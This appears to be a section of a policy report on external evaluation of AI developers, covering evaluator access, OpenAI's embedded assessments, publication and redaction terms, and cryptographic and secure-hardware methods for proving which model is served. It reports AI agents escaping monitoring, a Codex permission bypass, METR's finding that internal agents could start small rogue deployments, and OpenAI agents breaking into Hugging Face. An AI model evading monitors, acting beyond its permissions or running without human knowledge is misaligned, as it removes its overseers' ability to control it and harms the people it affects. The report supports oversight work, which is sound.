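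For an evaluator who wants to know what a company has deployed, the information column matters more than the model column. At AL1 the developer discloses the system prompt and the model's permissions, at AL2 the run settings, and at AL3 the design of the software that turns the model into an agent. Even at AL3, the evaluator relies on the developer's own statements for this information.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significantly more capable model, and AL3 for a step change. This is sensible, but someone has to judge the size of the change before outside testing begins, and usually only the developer has the evidence to do so. If the developer underestimates the change, the evaluator gets less access and is less likely to discover the mistake.

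More access also takes more time to use. The code of practice and the AEF-1 standard both call for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. It also leaves more time for the model to change before release.

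One kind of access can't always make up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, which is very hard to find by black-box testing even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset.

### Evidence that access helps

A direct test would give two teams the same model with known flaws, let only one team look inside it, and count the flaws each team found. The nearest evidence that Charnock and colleagues cite is from Che and colleagues (2025), who found that attacks on a model's internal state gave more robust results than prompts alone. This supports the case for access to the model, but it doesn't measure what evaluators gain from documents, source code or interviews. The evidence for those comes from individual cases.

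The clearest case is a test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions.

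Nobody could have tested this internal system through the public API. In a similar exercise at Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. At both companies, outsiders quickly found flaws that were new to the people running the system. But neither exercise had a comparison group, and a fresh team of the company's own engineers might have found as much in three weeks. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood haven't checked.

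### Internal models at four companies

In a pilot that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. Most outside evaluations assess a model that is about to go on sale. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

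Each company gave METR its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR needed this information because an agent's opportunity to go rogue depends on who is monitoring it. But the companies supplied both the models and the information, so METR relied on each company to declare its strongest model. Nuclear inspectors at Tuwaitha were in a similar position before 1991 because they checked the material Iraq had declared.

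The companies could not veto the public report, but they could remove or anonymise their own non-public information. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This helps readers judge whether the redactions affect the findings, but it is METR's own assessment, and METR admits that it left out some supporting details without marking the gaps.

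Companies could also leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator finds serious problems at 30% of companies and that half of those companies leave. Of every 100 companies, 15 with problems and 70 without would remain, so the published reports would show problems at about 18% of the remaining companies. Readers cannot know whether any company left METR's pilot.

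METR was unusually open about its other compromises. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell from the report which of the four was safest.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and one Redwood researcher examine its internal records. According to Mother Jones, they had two days on site at first and returned twice, for a total of six days.

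The team had far more material than it could read. METR's report of August 2026 found that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight-hour days for six days would have had about seven seconds to read each one. The team therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which it said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said that their analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details.

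Mother Jones cites this as a reason to doubt that the investigation was complete. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the criticism is fair and rests on the researchers' own words. It applies to some findings more than others. If an AI agent reports that a certain message shows the attack being planned, a person can check by opening the message, but checking a report that nothing else in the files matters would require reading the files. With a few more weeks on site, the researchers could at least have read a random sample of the files themselves and estimated how much the agents had missed.

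### The dispute over contact with METR

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. He wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers believe OpenAI used a pretext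 to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators.

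Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not publicly identified the information that the three supposedly mishandled. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an employee whose job is to brief METR might still tell it something the company had not cleared for release.

Whichever account is right, the dispute matters to evaluators because employees can tell them what to ask for. Pasechnik did this for the team that visited the Soviet biological sites in 1991. The dismissed researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs would have good reason to be careful.

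### OpenAI's November 2026 agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. In October, METR described what such access should include. It proposed, as quoted in Mother Jones, that evaluators of unreleased models ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

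Apollo also wants access equal to an employee's, including records that the developer might prefer to hide. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports one reason from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, he says, only someone with this kind of access can establish whether the developer trained it to do well on that test.

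On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. The table gives the main terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to |
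| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards success | A narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give the assessors much more access than an ordinary evaluation does. METR can sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from the run, and choose what to look for. Apollo gets relevant code and training data and can send queries to intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked mostly through an API, with a setup guide and written answers from OpenAI.

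Embedded evaluators still have less access than employees. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment is less extensive than METR had proposed. The proposal included a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

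Critics object most to the limits on assessors' access to employees and their messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

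Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably keeps rumors out of the reports, but it also means that an unlisted employee with bad news would probably have to reveal their identity to the company, and few may want to after the October dismissals.

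Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. None sets out to check which models OpenAI's customers receive, either. Apollo comes closest to addressing undeclared systems because it will look at models in internal use, but its access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. An employee who noticed an unfamiliar model name in a shared document could follow it up, whereas an assessor with a fixed list of models might never see the document and would need OpenAI's permission to investigate.

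### Developers' reasons and the critics' reply

According to CNA, Reuters reported in October that AI companies fear evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who review several companies could pass on know-how without meaning to. Deeper access to the model adds other risks. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator with a version that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack.

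Evaluators are also targets for hackers. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR has automated alerts for suspicious activity and tests its security at least once a year (METR, 2026). Smaller groups might struggle to match this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. METR's incidents lend some support to this view, although the Forum's members are the companies under assessment.

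Access also takes staff time. Engineers have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release. METR thanked employees at all four companies in its risk report for their substantial effort on a process that had no template.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries routinely handle these problems. Banks and drug companies, for example, let inspectors read sensitive documents on their premises. A developer can let evaluators study a model's internals through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers. It can also use temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. OpenAI did much of this in the summer. It escorted the METR and Redwood researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. Its November protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

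With these precautions in place, the risk of theft is a weak reason to stop an evaluator from reading code on site, and an even weaker reason to restrict conversations there, since a company can bind visitors to secrecy as it does its staff. Access to Slack is harder to justify because the messages may cover every project in the company as well as personal matters, and six weeks of reading them would teach a visitor a lot that has nothing to do with safety. A company could still let an evaluator run supervised searches on agreed topics.

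### Money and the right to publish

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could operate without any one company's support. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

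Goodfire's position is less clear. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Thezvi thinks its assessment looks more like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, and debugging a training run may well make models safer, but the public shouldn't count this as an independent audit.

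An unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission to come back. METR's decision to leave out some unflattering claims shows that this dependence can affect a report even without payment.

Confidentiality agreements usually also give the developer some control over what evaluators publish. The terms varied widely during 2026.

| Exercise | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|
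| METR's risk report on four companies | Each could redact its own information but couldn't veto the report |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI could redact the public summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo's pilot | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
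| Transluce's pilot | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions |

METR (2026) put the approval requirement for GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of its post, so readers at least knew about it. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring test, while the public got a broad summary.

A developer can weaken the evidence from an outside assessment more by editing the report than by blocking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator would give a safe model a favourable report 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. A favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. If the developer can only block unfavourable reports, the favourable ones that appear still have a ratio of 3. But if it can soften half of the unfavourable reports until they read as favourable, safe models get a favourable report 95% of the time and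 unsafe ones 65%, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions, but the example shows why Apollo and Transluce wanted the right to explain how redactions affected their reports.

Transluce can appeal a redaction to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so someone outside the company's management will see the findings about internal-only models, even though the public won't.

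Developers also want time to fix problems before assessors publish. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors ask for this, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such delays are normal in computer security, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but they mean that readers learn about an old system. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July and published their summary on 22 October, by which time OpenAI had expanded the monitoring.

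### Rights of access in law

All of these exercises depended on the companies' consent, but the EU AI Act lets the European Commission compel access. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the developer's information doesn't settle whether it complies with the Act, or when the Commission is investigating serious risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

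METR or Apollo couldn't use this power unless the Commission appointed them. The power may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally and never places on the European market, which is the kind of model METR examined in its risk report.

The code of practice accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes as appropriate access. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, a developer could satisfy the code with black-box access and minimal information, although they expect the standards to change over time.

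ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so evaluators can't use it to gain access if OpenAI refuses them.

A lawsuit could force OpenAI to disclose more records than the accord does. California sued the company in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, including those OpenAI has not put on an approved list.

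## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove which model is running?

Statistical identity tests can't check a developer that also supplies the reference model. With a cryptographic commitment, the developer publishes a short fingerprint of the tested model's weights and must later show that its answers came from weights with that fingerprint. The evaluator then needs only the fingerprint, not a trusted copy of the model.

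The fingerprint is usually a hash, a short string that a standard function computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The developer of a closed model can safely publish the hash because it gives no practical help in working out the weights.

A published hash doesn't by itself show which model a service is running, because a developer could publish the hash of one model and serve another. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March and the developer publishes its hash. In June, a hospital gets an answer from the service and wants to know whether the tested model produced it. The developer can link the answer to the hash using secure hardware, a cryptographic proof of the whole computation, or a check on a random part of the computation.

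### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out all other software, including the software of whoever runs the machine. Cai and colleagues describe how to run an AI service inside one, and *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system that checks the model's files at start-up. In a service of this kind, the hospital's question would go through these steps:

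1. When the server starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and its start-up files. One of these files checks the disk, which holds the program that runs the model.
2. That program hashes the weights and refuses to load them unless the result matches the published hash.
3. The program creates an encryption key inside the secure area. The processor then signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the software's hash, the key and a random number chosen by the hospital. The random number stops the developer from reusing an old report.
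4. The hospital's software checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the software's hash with the one it expects.
5. The hospital's software encrypts the question so that only the attested program can read it, and the answer returns over the same protected connection.

The attestation identifies the program that checks the weights, but someone still has to verify that the program does this. Cai and colleagues therefore say that the program must be open source, although the weights can stay private. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes TEEs for services that relay requests to AI models, warns that attestation shows which code is running but not that the code is harmless. Reviewers have to audit the source code and confirm that it compiles into a program with the attested hash.

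Secure hardware adds little computing overhead. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, with and without the trusted execution environment (TEE).

| Measurement | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% lower |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% lower |
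| Wait for first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |

Commercial services handle many requests at once, so the 3% figure is probably closest to what a provider would lose. But the largest models run across many chips, and a test on one chip can't measure the loss from protecting the data that passes between chips.

The hospital now has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer's word. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is reliable only if the TEE's design and the chip maker's signing system are sound and the list of approved hashes is up to date. The chips also have known weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the data passing between a processor and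 its memory with less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted signing keys from Intel processors, which would let an attacker forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer has if it runs its own data centre.

A few services already offer attestation. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in secure hardware, publishes a commitment to the weights and lets customers' software check on every request that the server is using those weights. The company says it has seen no other provider offer as strong a guarantee as its own. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* also describes attestation in Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud service for sensitive data from users' phones.

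The main commercial APIs don't offer attestation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found in September that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock let customers check attestations for the models they serve, and that Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such feature. It estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement to offer it within two to three years, because the secure hardware is already in commercial use.

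### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof can show the hospital that the committed weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a chip maker. The developer runs the model, then generates the proof as a file that anyone can check against the commitment, the question and the answer.

To make the proof, the developer's computer records every step of the calculation and expresses each one as an equation. If a step multiplies 3 by 4, for example, the recorded result minus 12 must equal zero. Checking a trillion equations one by one would take far too long, so the checker combines them. In a simplified version, the errors in the *n* equations are *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, and the checker picks a random number *r* and tests whether:

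*e*₁ + *e*₂*r* + *e*₃*r*² + … + *e*ₙ*r*ⁿ⁻¹ = 0

The sum is always zero if every step is correct, but if any step is wrong, at most *n* − 1 values of *r* make it zero. With a trillion steps and 2¹²⁴ possible values of *r*, a false record passes less than once in 10²⁵ attempts. Other techniques hide the weights and let the checker run this check without reading the record.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released a prototype called FlashProve. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. One H100 GPU processed about 110 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in roughly nine seconds.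 An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's report, cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve's main weakness is that it proves a slightly different model from the one a service would normally run. Ordinary AI software uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so the result can change with the chip or the order of additions. A proof needs a single correct result for every step, so FlashProve uses a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the most likely token.

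*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that in two sets of text the integer version picked a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would have only about a 0.1% chance (0.932^100) of matching throughout, if the differences were independent. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary software with the integer version's choices, and none matched at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail a strict check unless it served the integer version. FlashProve also has a looser rule that accepts some other tokens, but passing it is weaker evidence.

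FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. It can't detect whether the provider cut a reply short. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights. Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

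Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of a reply, as well as the stopping rule and the random choice of words, for sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

A provider could serve the integer version to everyone, possibly with little loss of quality. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's token at only 86.3% of positions. Average scores are also a poor measure of rare behaviour, so evaluators would need to run their safety tests on the integer version itself.

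### Checking a random part

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, save time by checking only a small random part of the calculation. A neural network calculates in layers, and each unit in a layer, called a neuron, takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before:

*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

Here *a*ⱼ is the neuron's value (its activation), the *w*ᵢⱼ are weights, the *a*ᵢ are the previous layer's activations, and φ is a fixed function.

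The developer commits to the weights once, after training, and then to all the activations for each answer. Both commitments use a Merkle tree, which hashes the values in small blocks, then hashes those hashes in groups until only one is left. The developer can later reveal a single value along with a few hashes that prove it was in the tree.

Once the developer has committed, the checker picks a random path from the output back to the input, with one neuron in each layer. The developer reveals the weights and activations that feed each neuron on the path, and the checker recomputes each weighted sum. For instance, if activations of 2 and 3 enter a neuron with weights of 0.5 and 1, the sum must be 4. A developer that ran a different model would have activations that don't fit the committed weights.

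In a test on Llama 2 7B, Anchuri and colleagues tried to pass off the base model as its chat version. The activations differed measurably on every path they tried. They also tried to forge activations to fit the committed weights, but none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing.

The method is much weaker against a developer who falsifies as little as possible. If a layer has 4,096 neurons and the developer falsifies only one, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting it, so the checker would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of catching it. Anchuri and colleagues say that protecting language models against every kind of cheating remains an open problem. The checker also sees some of the weights, which a developer of a closed model may not accept.

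Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes to combine random checks with zero-knowledge proofs, and to check ordinary floating-point calculations within a tolerance for rounding. In this preprint by an independent researcher, a hash of the developer's own commitment picks the sample, so anyone can verify the proof later. But a dishonest developer can keep making small changes to the commitment until it gets a lucky sample. If a fraction σ of the work is false, each attempt passes *k* random checks with probability (1 − σ)^*k*, so the chance that at least one of *Q* attempts passes is at most:

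*Q* × (1 − σ)^*k*

Song allows for a developer making 2⁶⁴ attempts to get a sample that misses the false work. If half the work is false, 105 checks reduce the chance that any attempt succeeds to 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in a trillion. If an auditor picks the sample after the developer has committed, the developer gets only one attempt, and 20 checks reduce the chance to about one in a million.

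Song's default settings give no guarantee of detecting a developer that falsifies just under half of the work. Lowering that detection threshold to 10% takes 691 checks instead of 105, and the proof then needs about 6.6 times as much computation. The largest complete proof that Song reports in detail took 450 seconds, for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

The table compares the cryptographic systems that researchers have measured on larger models. It includes zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, whose proving figures come from separate measurements in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

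| System | Largest model tested | Cost of proving | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | 72–94 times ordinary use | 19 MB | 17 seconds on 24 threads | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41–50 times | 106–477 MiB | 19–56 seconds on one core | No |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 249–341 times, on a 7-billion model | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
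| Random paths, Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds | No |

The overhead multiples aren't directly comparable because each team chose its own baseline. FlashProve's figure is relative to vLLM, a fast commercial-grade engine, running on eight H100s, while zkLLM's is relative to unmodified PyTorch, a general-purpose library that is usually slower. On a common baseline, FlashProve's lead over zkLLM would probably be larger.

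### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof for the hospital's answer shows that the model with the published hash produced it. The hospital also needs to know that this is the model the evaluator tested in March. An evaluator who holds the weights can compute the hash directly. One who tests through an API can ask for proofs or attestations with the test answers and check that they contain the same hash as those from the public service.

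Researchers have designed evaluations on this principle. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with a given commitment achieved a given score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run safety benchmarks inside a TEE without the developer revealing the weights or the auditor revealing the questions. According to Infobae, Anthropic says one possible use of FlashProve is to confirm that the tested model is the public one.

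A proof about the weights doesn't cover the rest of the deployed system. For example, none of the changes behind the Claude Code problems of spring 2026 required new weights, so a proof of the weights could have passed throughout.

Developers could commit to more than the weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes an attestation that also covers the rules for filtering and altering output, the settings for choosing words, the serving code and the time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed record that ties the model, the inputs and a fixed system prompt to an output. Song's design covers hidden prompts, but its first version leaves out content from separate models, such as external classifiers. That version also can't show whether information from outside tools is true.

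The developer might also provide proofs for only some of its answers. If the hospital's software rejects every answer without a valid proof, the hospital is protected, but customers who don't check could be getting a different model. Attestation takes little enough computation to cover every request. Zero-knowledge proofs take 72 times the normal computation, which is too much to cover every request, but an auditor could wait until the developer has given its answers and then choose which ones it has to prove.

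For example, an auditor could collect answers through ordinary paid accounts and then demand proofs for a random selection. Checking 59 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching a developer that sends 5% of requests to another model, according to the sampling formula that weapons inspectors use. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about nine minutes to produce 59 proofs of 1,024 tokens each. Catching substitution in one request in 1,000 with the same probability would take about 3,000 proofs, or just under eight hours. This would work only if the developer served the integer version, each proof covered the whole reply, and the developer couldn't recognise the auditor's accounts when it answered.

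A valid proof also does not show that the model is safe. If the committed model has a backdoor that the evaluator missed, its harmful answers will still come with valid proofs.

### When the assessed party owns the hardware

Cloud customers use TEEs to protect their data from the company that runs the servers, which normally has little reason to attack its own machines. A developer or state under evaluation may have a strong reason to do so, as well as engineers and unlimited time alone with the equipment, so attacks like TEE.fail are a much more serious threat to evaluators than to cloud customers. A state may also refuse to rely on a foreign chip maker, whose government might be able to obtain the signing keys.

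Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because they are equally hard to forge on any hardware. But they cover only the answers the owner chooses to prove, so a state could prove every answer it shows inspectors and run another model on the rest of its computers.

To rule this out at a known site, inspectors would have to account for everything its computers do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) examines how the operator of a computing cluster could show that it ran no undeclared work, without relying on trusted processors. It proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves the cluster. Inspectors could then rerun a random sample of the recorded work with the declared model, on separate hardware that both sides trust.

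Floating-point rounding would keep the rerun from matching exactly, so inspectors would need a comparison that tolerates small differences. *TOPLOC* describes a method that stores 258 bytes about the model's activations for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. The check requires the model's weights, so a state would have to allow their use at a site that it and the inspectors both guard.

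Nobody has yet shown that a complete system of this kind works against a determined state. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a first high-level design and invites critics to find flaws in it before laboratory testing. The devices that record the traffic would sit in the host's building, so the two sides would have the same trouble trusting them as they have trusting warhead detectors.

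## Can outsiders detect an AI system that was never declared?

A cryptographic proof is useful only if an evaluator has a declared model to check. With an undeclared model, evaluators have no hash to compare and no service to query. A company can train a model and use it for its own research without releasing it, and a state can do the same in a building that outsiders don't know about. IAEA inspectors face a similar problem with undeclared nuclear sites, but they can collect particles that enriched uranium leaves behind, whereas a model is only a file that fits on a few disks.

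Outsiders therefore have to look for the things a model needs, such as chips and electricity, or for its effects on other people.

| Sign | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How many chips exist and who bought them | Where the chips are now and what they run |
| Data-centre construction | The location and rough size of a large site | Whose models run there, if any |
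| Electricity and heat | Roughly how much computing a site could do | Which model is doing it |
| Network traffic | How much data a site exchanges with others | What encrypted traffic contains |
| Staff and whistleblowers | That a model exists, and what it is for | Anything the person wasn't told |
| Effects on others | That an AI system did something | Whose system it was |

Chips, buildings, power and traffic can show that an organisation has the computing capacity to train or run a powerful model, but not whether it has done so or what the model can do.

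### Counting chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how many chips someone could hide, using figures from the research organisation Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

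This limit holds only if the known owners are hiding nothing. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites, and has identified the buildings that house about 3 million of the chips, or 15%. At least another 12 million chips have a known owner but no confirmed building.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Advances in distributed training will let many small sites work together, so finding the large ones may not be enough. Chips are also easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, much as American inspectors watched the gate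 at Votkinsk, but they would still have to find the chips that left before counting began.

A dispute about the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how hard it is to count the chips that even a well-known company has. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The following month, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation. Both figures could be right, since DeepSeek's covers one training run and SemiAnalysis's covers all the chips the company could use.

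Outsiders can partly check the smaller figure. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and the company said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2.8 million chip-hours, the H800 chips would have had to average about a third of their advertised speed at 16-bit precision, which is plausible. But the token count comes from DeepSeek, and the calculation leaves out earlier experiments and any chips that worked on something else.

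Outsiders would need purchase records or an inventory to check the larger figure. In June 2025, an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, chips that US rules barred from export to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* that September described the chips that trained another model, R1, but didn't list the company's whole stock, so it didn't settle the dispute.

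### Buildings, power and heat

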